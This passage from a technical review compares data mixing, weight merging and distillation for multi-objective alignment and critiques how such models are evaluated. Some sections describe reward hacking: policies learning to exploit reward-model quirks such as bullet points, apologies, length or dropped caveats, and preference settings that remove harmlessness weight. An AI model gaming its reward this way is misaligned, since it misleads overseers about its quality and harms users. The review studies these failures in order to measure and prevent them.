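The comparison also favours merging because it includes many merging methods, which gives merging more chances to win. Only three of the 12 existing merging methods beat Hummer on Llama, and only three on Mistral, so a developer who picked one at random would probably have done better with Hummer. TSVM was the only one that beat Hummer on both models.

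### AutoMixAlign: adjusting the mixture during training

Fixed proportions are a weakness of ordinary data mixing, because some objectives take longer to learn than others. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, adjust the proportions during training. They first train a specialist for each objective with DPO and record its loss on every training example. They then train a single generalist model, and compare its loss on each example z with the specialist's:

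excess loss = max(loss_generalist(z) − loss_specialist(z), 0).

Training minimises the average excess loss on whichever objective the generalist is furthest behind the specialist. If the specialist's loss on an example is 0.40 and the generalist's is 0.55, the excess is 0.15. If the generalist's loss falls to 0.35, the excess is zero and the example no longer affects training.

One version of the algorithm, AMA-R, changes how much each objective counts in the loss. At each step it multiplies each objective's weight by e raised to the power of its average excess loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Two objectives with equal weights and excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1 would get new weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. The other version, AMA-S, draws more examples from the objective that is behind. Both keep a small minimum share for every objective.

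This is a max-min rule that uses the specialist's loss to estimate the attainable loss. MAESTRO's adaptive sampling had no such estimate.

Corrado and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on three combinations of objectives and averaged the scores over several benchmarks. For helpfulness and coding, AMA-R scored 41.75, AMA-S 40.19 and equal merging 39.43. For helpfulness and harmlessness, AMA-R scored 53.50, AMA-S 53.81 and equal merging 50.51. For all three objectives, AMA-R scored 54.38, AMA-S 53.18 and equal merging 51.50.

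Tuning the coefficients improved merging in one case. The merge of the helpfulness and coding specialists scored 40.43, above AMA-S, with three quarters of the weight on helpfulness. But when the helpfulness and harmlessness specialists were merged in the same proportions, the share of non-toxic responses fell to 78.17%, from 99.96% at equal weights.

Adapting the sampling proportions seems to add little once the excess loss is in use. With three objectives, ordinary training that sampled each objective equally scored 44.96. Switching to the excess loss with equal sampling raised the score to 52.05, and adapting the sampling as well raised it only to 53.18. Adaptive sampling without the cutoff at zero scored 51.42, so either change achieved most of the improvement. The cutoff probably helps because it stops the generalist from overfitting an objective it has already learned. Without it, AMA-S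 fell below the starting model on one of the two coding tests.

AutoMixAlign takes about twice as much training as ordinary mixing or merging, whatever the number of objectives. The first half of that training produces the specialists, so a developer can also merge them and check whether the second half is worth doing.

### Distilling several specialists into one student

In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the specialists act as teachers and correct text that the student writes. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tests a version with one teacher per domain. Each training step works as follows:

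1. Draw prompts from all the domains. The experiment used 256 prompts per step.
2. Have the student write several responses to each prompt, in this case four.
3. Pass each response to the teacher for that prompt's domain, which computes its own next-token probabilities at every position.
4. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

A common loss for the last step is

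Σ_t KL(π_student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, y_<t)).

Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the teacher gives them 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.8·log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19, and training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. The student gets a correction like this at every token, whereas a pass-or-fail reward gives it one number for the whole response.

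Off-policy distillation is simpler. The teachers generate the responses, and the student learns to reproduce them by ordinary fine-tuning. But the training text contains only the teachers' responses, so the student gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes.

The two forms also combine teachers differently when several of them judge the same prompt. Suppose the student minimises a weighted sum of its divergences from the teachers over complete responses. This sum can be rewritten as

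w₁·KL(π ‖ π₁) + … + w_k·KL(π ‖ π_k) = KL(π ‖ π_w) − log Z,

where π_w = π₁^w₁ · … · π_k^w_k / Z. The best student is therefore π_w, the weighted product that Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD) approximates at every token. Fine-tuning on the teachers' responses, mixed in the same proportions, leads to the weighted average of their probabilities instead. That average is equivalent to picking a teacher at random for each answer, so for helpfulness and harmlessness the on-policy form is more likely to produce a compromise.

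The experiment doesn't test this, because each prompt had only one teacher. Using one teacher per prompt suits mathematics and coding, where the prompt shows which specialist should answer, but it works less well for helpfulness and harmlessness, which can both matter in the same response.

### Five domains of reinforcement learning

*To Mix or To Merge* applies all three approaches to mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks (using tools over several turns). The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on example answers and then trained it with GRPO, using automatic checks as rewards. They trained five specialists for 400 steps each and one model on the mixed data for 1,000 steps.

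| Method | Average over nine benchmarks | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed training | 61.18 | 10,051 |
| Specialists, plain averaging | 53.74 | 15,779 |
| Specialists, TIES merging | 61.00 | 15,779 |
| Specialists, on-policy distillation | 61.57 | 17,230 |

Apart from plain averaging, the methods' scores are too close to rank, but mixed training took 58% as many GPU hours as training the specialists and distilling them. When the researchers cut the specialists to 200 steps each, for the same total of 1,000 steps, the merged model scored 57.03, about four points below mixed training. Off-policy distillation scored 60.53, a point below on-policy distillation.

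Plain averaging did badly probably because it shrinks every specialist's changes to a fifth of their size. The model scored an average of 48.0 on these benchmarks before reinforcement learning, so plain averaging kept less than half of the improvement the other methods achieved. Task arithmetic, which adds the specialists' changes together and scales the total, scored 60.22.

The domains interfered little and sometimes helped each other. Training on mathematics, coding or science improved scores in the other two. Training on any other single domain didn't help with agent tasks, yet both the mixed model and the distilled student beat the agent specialist on the agent benchmark. These five skills are well suited to mixing because they don't inherently conflict the way helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes do.

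Mixed training had the worrying side effect of making the model worse at judging its own reasoning. Each model judged whether its reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer, and its verdicts were compared with the truth. The mixed model averaged 58.1, compared with 82.3 for weight merging and 81.0 for on-policy distillation. On instruction following, the mixed model scored only 27.5.

*To Mix or To Merge* interprets this as a severe loss of the ability to verify reasoning, but the scoring allows other explanations. Responses with no readable verdict were counted as "insufficient". The mixed model followed 93.5% of the instructions correctly, so most of those verdicts would be wrong. The model may have become worse at judging reasoning, become overcautious, or ignored the required format. A developer who plans to use a model to check its own work should test this before choosing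 mixed training.

### Why do the comparisons disagree?

The next table gives results from the three studies. "Ordinary mixing" means fixed proportions, and where a study tried two versions, the table shows the better one. The first two rows show percentage gains and the others show average scores, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Ordinary mixing | Best mixing | Plain averaging | Best merging |
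| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues, Llama | 3.85 | 10.16 | 7.39 | 14.97 |
| Yang and colleagues, Mistral | 0.18 | 1.53 | 0.04 | 3.36 |
| Corrado and colleagues, helpfulness and coding | 35.47 | 41.75 | 39.43 | 40.43 |
| Corrado and colleagues, helpfulness and harmlessness | 53.21 | 53.81 | 50.51 | 50.51 |
| Corrado and colleagues, three objectives | 50.95 | 54.38 | 51.50 | 51.50 |
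| *To Mix or To Merge*, five domains | 61.18 | 61.18 | 53.74 | 61.00 |

Plain averaging beats ordinary mixing in three of the six tests and loses in the other three. Two of the three studies introduce a method, one for merging and one for mixing, and in each the best-performing method is of the kind the study introduces. The third study finds a near tie between merging and mixing. Corrado and colleagues tried only linear averaging for merging, not TIES or TSVM, and Yang and colleagues did not try any mixing method like AutoMixAlign.

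The effort put into a method therefore seems to matter more than whether it combines data or weights. A developer starting from scratch can save compute by training on mixed data, at least for skills that don't conflict. If good specialists already exist, trying a merge takes almost no compute.

### Specialists trained by reinforcement learning merge better

How specialists are trained also affects how well they merge. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, coding, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking. For each task, they made one specialist by supervised fine-tuning on example answers and another with GRPO. They then merged the specialists in pairs and measured how much of each specialist's performance the merged model kept.

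| Task | Supervised, before | Supervised, after TIES | GRPO, before | GRPO, after TIES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 61.9 | 56.8 | 64.6 | 63.3 |
| Coding | 60.5 | 58.0 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| Instruction following | 63.9 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Logic puzzles | 86.2 | 35.8 | 85.2 | 64.6 |
| Ranking | 52.8 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 53.1 |

Ren and colleagues report that merging lowered scores by an average of 19% for the supervised specialists and 7.1% for those trained with GRPO. The 19% figure is too low because the five supervised scores before merging average 65.1, not 61.5 as the paper states. The corrected loss is about 23%, so the advantage of reinforcement learning is larger than reported. With plain averaging, the corrected losses are 26% for the supervised specialists and 17% for the GRPO specialists. The general pattern also held for two other reinforcement learning algorithms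 and for models with 3 and 24 billion parameters.

Ren and colleagues offer three reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses, which changes its parameters less than training on text from other sources. For mathematics, the overall size of the parameter change was 6.50 with supervised fine-tuning on the original examples, 2.36 with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and 0.78 with reinforcement learning. The error in merging grows roughly with the square of the distance between specialists, so this difference could explain much of the result.

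The second reason is that updates shrink as the model improves. If a response earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and the model passes with probability p, the average size of the advantage before standardisation is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.18 when p is 0.9. Supervised fine-tuning has no such factor, so it keeps updating the model on answers it has already learned.

This argument is weaker for helpfulness and harmlessness. GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so with pass-or-fail rewards the average size of the advantage falls more slowly, to 0.6 when p is 0.9. A learned reward model gives graded scores, and standardising them gives the advantages the same spread however similar the responses are, so the advantages need not shrink at all.

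The third reason is that reinforcement learning also learns from bad responses. When Ren and colleagues removed updates from responses with negative advantages, the average score on three tasks fell from 73.4 to 68.8, and the specialists lost more performance when merged.

A program can check the answers to all five tasks, and the experiments don't include DPO. DPO learns from good and bad responses, like reinforcement learning, but usually from a fixed dataset, like supervised fine-tuning. It is therefore unclear how well these findings apply to the DPO specialists that many alignment studies merge.

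### Training specialists to be mergeable

Training each supervised specialist on some data for the other objectives can make the specialists easier to merge. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to build one fixed model. Bone Soup does something similar with rewards, but to support adjustable preferences.

Specialists trained only on their own objective can merge badly. When mathematics and coding specialists based on Qwen3-4B were merged, raising the coding specialist's share reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from about 85% to below 50%, and no intermediate merge matched both specialists. Another experiment merged a model that answers directly with one that reasons at length first. The instruction about which to do mostly had no effect, and the merged model behaved like whichever specialist had the larger share.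 Both problems largely disappeared when each specialist got 70% of its data from its own objective and 30% from the other.

Choosing such proportions by trial and error would require many training runs. Kim and colleagues avoid this with an approximation from earlier work: for small amounts of fine-tuning, merging pure specialists in proportions of 0.7 and 0.3 gives roughly the same model as training on data mixed in those proportions. They can therefore evaluate merged models to find promising mixtures. The full method, Mixture-Trained Merging, repeats four steps:

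1. Train one specialist per objective from the current base model. In the first round, each uses only its own data.
2. Merge the specialists with many different coefficients and evaluate every merged model on all the objectives.
3. Make the merge with the highest average score the base model for the next round.
4. For each objective, find the merge that scores highest on it without letting the others fall below set limits, and use its coefficients to choose the next data mixture.

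Suppose the best merge for mathematics uses 0.7 of the mathematics specialist and 0.3 of the coding specialist, and the best merge for coding uses 0.2 of the mathematics specialist and 0.8 of the coding specialist. In round two, the mathematics specialist trains on 70% mathematics and 30% code, and the coding specialist trains on 20% mathematics and 80% code. If the best mathematics merge in that round uses 0.9 of the mathematics specialist and 0.1 of the coding specialist, the round-three mathematics specialist trains on 0.9·70% + 0.1·20% = 65% mathematics. Starting each round from a merged model also keeps the specialists from drifting further and further apart.

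For mathematics, coding and instruction following, this method had the highest average score on both Qwen3-4B and a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. It beat linear merging, TIES, DARE and a single model trained on the best mixture found through merging. The last comparison suggests that merging has benefits beyond finding a good mixture. Kim and colleagues calculate that the method used 70–75% as much training as the pure specialists, but this excludes the compute used to evaluate the merged models.

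The chosen proportions may partly transfer to other models. Kim and colleagues reused the proportions from Qwen3-4B on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, without a new search. The average score was 37.53, compared with 34.14 for an equal merge and 33.37 for an equal data mixture. However, the mathematics score was 32.00, five points lower than with the equal merge, so developers who care about every objective should still check each score.

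Kim and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. According to Ren and colleagues, supervised specialists lose the most performance when merged, so mixture training may have a smaller advantage over merging when specialists are trained with reinforcement learning. Mixture training is also untested on helpfulness and harmlessness, where data for one objective may teach the opposite of data for the other.

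### Searching for merge weights

Developers who merge specialists have to choose the coefficients. With two specialists and one coefficient, they can try eleven values from 0 to 1. Some methods have many more settings, such as separate coefficients for different groups of layers, and trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. Four settings with eleven values each give 14,641 combinations, and developers would have to build a model for each one and run it on every benchmark.

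*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* introduces MOBO-Merge, which chooses each trial based on the results so far. It starts by testing the original specialists and a few spread-out combinations. It then fits a statistical model to the scores on each objective to predict how any untried combination would score and how uncertain that prediction is. The next trial is the combination with the largest expected increase in hypervolume. A combination with a slightly lower predicted score may be worth trying if its uncertainty is large, because it has a better chance of extending the Pareto front. The algorithm updates its predictions after each trial and repeats the process. Mixture-Trained Merging uses the same kind of search in its second step.

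In the experiments, MOBO-Merge ran 100 such trials, using 30% of each benchmark's questions to guide the search and the rest to test the results. The table shows the hypervolume on the test questions for merges of three Llama-3.1-8B models, with instruction following, mathematics and coding as objectives.

| Merging method | Settings to choose | MOBO-Merge | Random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
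| Linear | 2 | 0.0430 | 0.0367 |
| TIES | 6 | 0.0429 | 0.0055 |
| Linear, with four groups of layers | 8 | 0.0634 | 0.0289 |

MOBO-Merge beat random search in 11 of 12 comparisons across two model families. The exception was a linear merge of two Qwen models, which has only one coefficient, and the difference was tiny. Both methods got 100 trials, but MOBO-Merge also got a set of initial combinations, including the unmerged specialists, which gave it a small advantage. That advantage could matter for TIES in the table, where random search found very few good merges.

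More settings also didn't guarantee a better result. TIES was the best method in three of the four combinations of model family and number of specialists, and layer groups were best in the fourth. None of the objectives concerned safety. A search that included safety would need tests that are hard to game, because trying 100 merges and keeping those with the best scores can also select for quirks of the tests.

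### What developers report doing

Companies have used all three approaches in released models. According to *To Mix or To Merge*, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were trained with reinforcement learning on several domains at once, while the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained separate specialists and then combined them. The paper cites the last two as leading systems that favour on-policy distillation, despite its small advantage over weight merging. It suggests that developers probably favour distillation because they can adjust each teacher's influence and the schedule during training. It also notes that these developers published little about how the alternatives compare.

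Other companies also report averaging weights, though often for a different purpose. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes averaging models from runs with different data or settings, for both reward models and policies. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 mentions weight-averaged reward models, the technique behind WARM. Averaging similar models mainly makes the result more reliable and doesn't by itself balance objectives. Meta did not publish the averaging weights or the size of the gain, and Google did not say how many reward models it averaged. Cohere's 2025 report on Command A describes a method closer to the merging in this section. The company trained separate experts for different capabilities and merged their weights into one model.

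## Do the usual tests show that the resulting model is aligned?

The usual tests do not show on their own that the model is aligned. They measure how highly a few reward models score a system's responses. A higher score may mean that the responses are better, or that the system has learned to produce what those reward models overrate.

Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both used a typical test of helpfulness and harmlessness. The system answers 1,500 "red-teaming" prompts, which are meant to provoke harmful answers, under each of eleven preference vectors, giving 16,500 responses. Two open reward models score each response, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and no person rates the responses. Averaging the scores over the prompts gives one point per preference vector, and the hypervolume and mean inner product (MIP) each summarize the eleven points as a single number.

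### One set of reward models for training and testing

Xie and colleagues use open reward models twice. Before training, reward models score both responses in each pair on each objective, and UniARM learns to prefer the higher-scoring response for that objective. After training, reward models score the responses that UniARM guides. The paper lists only one set of reward models for each task, so the same ones appear to be used both times.

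Suppose the helpfulness reward model adds a point for any bulleted list, regardless of content. It will then label the bulleted response as better in many close pairs, and UniARM will learn from those labels to steer towards lists. The same reward model will add the extra point in the test. If one system improves real quality by 1 point without lists, and another improves it by 0.5 points and always uses lists, the second will gain 1.5 points and the first only 1.

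PARM can benefit from such a loop too, so the loop doesn't necessarily explain UniARM's lead. But UniARM's extra loss term trains on the weighted total of the reward models' scores, which is almost exactly what MIP measures. In Lin and colleagues' safety test, the training labels come with the dataset. But the two reward models that score the results come from the team that published it, so they may share the dataset's mistakes.

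Shi and colleagues used off-the-shelf reward models both to train their PPO specialists and to evaluate Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD). They acknowledge that higher rewards alone are "not a complete argument" for a new method because of over-optimisation. A natural check is the KL divergence from the reference model, but they say they couldn't measure it directly because MOD doesn't produce a policy to sample from. They print example responses instead, in which readers could spot gibberish but would be unlikely to notice a subtle bias.

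Some measurement of KL divergence was still possible. If a policy always gives the same response y to a prompt x, its divergence from the reference model is −log π_ref(y|x), which can be computed from the reference model. This value isn't comparable with the divergence of a policy that samples, but it could be used to compare MOD with a merged model that also picks the most probable token at each step.

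*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the standard experiment on over-optimisation. A "gold" reward model labels the pairs used to train a smaller reward model, a policy is trained against the smaller model, and the gold model then scores that policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the gold score is the truth by construction, so the gap between the two models' scores measures over-optimisation. The usual multi-objective test has only one of these scores, so it can't measure the gap.

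A ranking can reverse when a separate model does the scoring. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each picked the best of up to 405 responses to a prompt. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gave its own picks the highest scores of the three, but a separate gold model rated those picks lowest. Such errors can have a simple cause. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If a harmlessness reward model did the same, a system could raise its score by apologising more.

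### Hypervolume depends on an arbitrary zero

Suppose one method produces two results, (1, 4) and (4, 1), and another produces a single balanced result, (3, 3). The reference point and the scale of the rewards determine which method has the larger hypervolume.

| Method | Reference point (0, 0) | Reference point (−5, −5) | Reference point (−5, −5), all scores multiplied by 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
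| Two extreme results | 7 | 72 | 1,125 |
| One balanced result | 9 | 64 | 1,225 |

A distant reference point favours extreme results, because each one dominates a long strip of the plane that the balanced result does not. Multiplying the scores by 10 makes the same reference point relatively close again, and the balanced method then ranks higher.

Adding 5 to every score has the same effect as moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (−5, −5). Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so this shift is arbitrary, yet it reverses the hypervolume ranking. If developers multiply one reward by 10 and move the reference point to match, every hypervolume grows tenfold. The ranking and the percentage differences stay the same, but a 20-point difference becomes 200 points.

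Neither Lin and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues give the reference point a value when they define hypervolume. Their formula is also written for quantities to be minimised, so readers have to guess how they applied it to rewards. In their tests, the better methods usually lead on MIP as well, so I doubt that the choice of reference point explains the whole ranking. Readers could check this if the reference point and the raw averages were published.

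Changing the scale of one reward can also change which result MIP ranks higher. At equal weights, a result of (4, 1) scores 2.5 and one of (1, 3) scores 2. If the second reward is multiplied by 10, the first result scores 7 and the second 15.5. The rewards in these tests do have different ranges. In Xie and colleagues' example about vandalising a classroom, the range of the harmlessness scores (−44.25 to 18.13) is about three times that of the helpfulness scores (−5.69 to 14.38).

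### What averages hide

A model's average score can improve while its worst responses stay dangerous. Suppose one system scores 10 for harmlessness on 99% of prompts and −40 on the other 1%. Its average is 9.5, which is higher than that of a system that scores 9 on every prompt. On 1,500 test prompts, the first system would have 15 serious failures, and neither hypervolume nor MIP would show them.

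Even a perfect record on 1,500 prompts leaves a lot of room. If a system fails on one prompt in 500, it has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,500. A service that receives a million similar requests would then produce about 2,000 failures. (Red-teaming prompts are much more dangerous than ordinary ones, so the rate in normal use should be lower. An attacker, however, can keep trying until something works.)

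Averaging over prompts also makes control look smoother than it is. In the classroom example, PARM gave an identical refusal at three neighbouring preference vectors, and UniARM gave the same answer at two. A user who switched between those vectors would have seen no change, though the average over many prompts could still have moved. Papers could show this by reporting the share of prompts on which the scores move in the requested direction.

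### Small models and few objectives

The main comparisons use base models from 2023, such as Alpaca, Llama 2 and TÜLU 2, usually with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Alpaca learned from example answers and had no preference training, so a reward model can easily make it safer. A recent model that already refuses most dangerous requests has less room to improve, and its remaining failures are probably harder to fix. Karouzos and Aletras used newer models but did not test MOD, GenARM or PARM on them.

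The responses are also short. Xie and colleagues' three-objective test limits them to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. These tests don't measure whether a preference vector still works as intended when a model writes a long report or carries out a task with tools.

Most tests use two or three objectives, partly because the usual grid of preference vectors grows so fast as objectives are added. With ten objectives, the grid would have 92,378 vectors, so researchers would have to test a sample and could easily miss the combinations that fail.

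### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

If researchers could identify accurate reward models beforehand, high scores from those models would be more convincing.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark meant to predict how useful a reward model will be. Its 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users, cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. In most categories, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The ties category uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without scoring "red" much higher than "green". Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

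Benchmark scores predict well how reward models perform in best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt, and the models' benchmark scores had a 0.87 correlation with performance on the responses they chose.

The benchmark's predictions for reinforcement learning are much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter policy, which started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks, against 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, close to the 60.3 of a policy trained with DPO. The policy's scores dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy in those cases. They conclude that accuracy is necessary but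 "not sufficient", and advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of downloading the model. That advice matters for multi-objective work, which often relies on downloaded reward models.

The contrast makes sense because choosing among 16 responses can't move a policy far from the original model. The KL divergence between the two is at most about log N − (N−1)/N, which is 1.84 for N = 16. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, to text where the benchmark gives little information about the reward model's accuracy.

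Other studies mostly agree that benchmark scores poorly predict the results of training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a negative correlation between top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores tracked reward model quality overall, but a higher score didn't necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. It also found that the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, while response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

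Newer benchmarks haven't solved this. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with policy improvement, while accuracy on prompts like those used in training was a better predictor. The study used ArmoRM as the "ground truth" for improvement, so it too relies on a reward model's scores. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.37 with their ranking after PPO, which is low but higher than the 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternatives.

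*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing between two responses. On pairs from RewardBench 2, one chose correctly 87.9% of the time and the other 88.5%. Lai and colleagues then trained the same eight-billion-parameter policy against each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent benchmarks the policy trained against the slightly more accurate reward model collapsed, while the other kept improving.

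They attribute this to correct choices made for bad reasons. In their illustration, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the better answer uses bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements learns to write bullet points. The reward model behind the collapse gave unsound reasons for 36.7% of its correct choices, compared with 20.1% for the other.

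Across all seven reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.382 with the policy's results. When the score also required sound reasoning, as judged by another model, Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation rose to 0.924. The gap depends heavily on the one collapse. For the other six reward models, the published scores give correlations of about 0.66 and 0.81, so checking the reasoning still helps, but much less.

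I would therefore use a benchmark to rule out poor reward models and then compare the policies that the remaining ones produce.

### Responses written to fool a reward model

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of benchmark, which tests reward models on flawed responses that resemble good ones. Two attorneys prepared questions and sound answers about law, policy and compliance. A language model then rewrote each answer with one deliberate flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing step in the argument, while keeping its length and structure. Law students reviewed the results. Together with 419 pairs from an older benchmark, the full set has 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of flaw.

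On the 967 pairs reserved for testing, eight open reward models preferred the sound response in 67.5–84.1% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Results were again much worse for some kinds of flaw than the averages suggest. One reward model that scored 74.2% overall preferred the sound response in only 21.4% of the pairs testing "hedge stripping", the removal of appropriate caveats. Larger models did not reliably score higher. One with 20 billion parameters scored 79.9%, while one with 3 billion scored 82.8%.

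This matters for the usual test because a confident answer without caveats may look more helpful. A system with a high weight on helpfulness could then move up the measured front by dropping warnings that users need. The benchmark shows that many reward models would reward these flaws, but not how often a policy would learn them in training.

Liu and colleagues also propose a repair. They take pairs of responses that fooled the reward model, average the differences between the internal states of the flawed and sound responses, and remove the part of the reward direction v that lies along this average. Without retraining, the reward model then chose the sound response more often on the targeted flaws, by 21.1 percentage points. For some reward models, though, accuracy on the other flaws fell slightly. The method also needs examples of a flaw to correct it, so it doesn't replace a test for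 unknown flaws.

### When following the user's weights is unsafe

A system that follows any preference vector will also follow one that gives harmlessness no weight. Lin and colleagues describe PARM's response at that setting as helpful but potentially harmful. The setting is an ordinary input, so anyone who can choose the vector can get this response without bypassing a safeguard.

This counts as success under the usual metrics. In Xie and colleagues' classroom example, a response written with all the weight on helpfulness scored 14.38 for helpfulness and −44.25 for harmlessness, while a refusal scored −5.28 and 15.32. For a user who requests (1, 0), the harmlessness score is multiplied by zero, so the first response adds 14.38 to the MIP calculation and the refusal would add −5.28. A system that refuses dangerous requests at every setting can therefore get a lower MIP than one that doesn't.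 It may also get a lower hypervolume, because it doesn't reach the most helpful end of the front.

The obvious remedy is a safety floor that users can't change:

maximise w₁·r₁(x,y) + … + w_k·r_k(x,y), subject to r_harmlessness(x,y) ≥ c,

where the developer sets c and it is the same for every preference vector. Suppose three responses score (9, −6), (6, 2) and (0, 5) for helpfulness and harmlessness. Without a floor, a user who cares only about helpfulness gets the first. With c = 0 they get the second, and a user who cares only about harmlessness still gets the third. People keep their choice among acceptable answers.

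Setting a minimum weight on harmlessness is easier but weaker, because enough helpfulness can still outweigh harm in a weighted sum.

Agnihotri trains with thresholds of this general kind and plots the Pareto fronts for several harmlessness thresholds, so a developer can see how much a stricter threshold lowers performance on the other objectives. Xie and colleagues recommend adding safety filters to their system. A filter that checks the finished response doesn't depend on the preference vector, so no choice of weights can turn it off.

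If the floor is too high, the system will refuse legitimate requests from novelists, doctors or security researchers. The floor also relies on a harmlessness score that can be wrong in the ways described above, and it only binds people who use the developer's service, since anyone with the specialists' weights can combine them without it. Still, one user shouldn't decide how much harm to other people is acceptable, though tone, length and humour can stay fully adjustable.

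### A stronger test

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends following up a high reward with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Researchers have used most of these methods, but seldom together and seldom on steerable systems.

The easiest improvement is to use different reward models for training and evaluation. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares four reward models by training a policy on each, with the same prompts, starting model and settings, and then scoring the policies with evaluators not used in training. A multi-objective version would reserve at least one reward model per objective for evaluation, preferably one with different training data and a different base model. If a method beats the others only on the reward models it was trained with, its lead is probably due to over-optimisation.

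People should also rate a sample of the responses, as they did for Safe RLHF. For a steerable system, raters could compare two responses to the same prompt from different preference vectors, shown in random order, and say which is more helpful and which is safer. This would test whether changing the preference vector has the intended effect. A few hundred comparisons can reveal a large failure of control, but not a rare safety failure.

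Researchers should also compare methods at the same KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose one method reaches a reward of 3 at a divergence of 20 and another reaches 2.5 at a divergence of 5. The first method may be better, or it may only have had a weaker KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* compares its reward models at matched divergences from 0 to 5, which is easy for best-of-N because N determines the divergence. With trained policies, researchers would have to adjust the penalty weight β until the divergences match, or plot held-out reward against divergence for each method.

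Adversarial testing has to cover the preference vectors as well as the prompts. An attacker can choose both, and an attack prompt that fails at (0.5, 0.5) may succeed at (0.9, 0.1). Researchers should report the share of unsafe responses at the worst vector that users can select, along with the average over all vectors. The test should also include negative weights and weights above one if they are possible.

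A worst-case test can also cover possible errors in the reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) scores a policy by the lowest reward it would get from any reward function that has a given correlation with the measured one on the reference policy's behaviour. Without further assumptions, this score can be arbitrarily low if the policy does things the reference policy never does, because the correlation doesn't constrain the reward for them. Restricting the possible rewards, for instance to weighted sums of known features, makes the test usable.

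Tests should also include abilities that none of the objectives cover. One of Lai and colleagues' policies improved from 26.5 to 53.1 on a chat benchmark, but its score on a mathematics competition fell from 67.6 to 58.3. A Pareto front for helpfulness and harmlessness could have shown the improvement in chat without showing the decline in mathematics.
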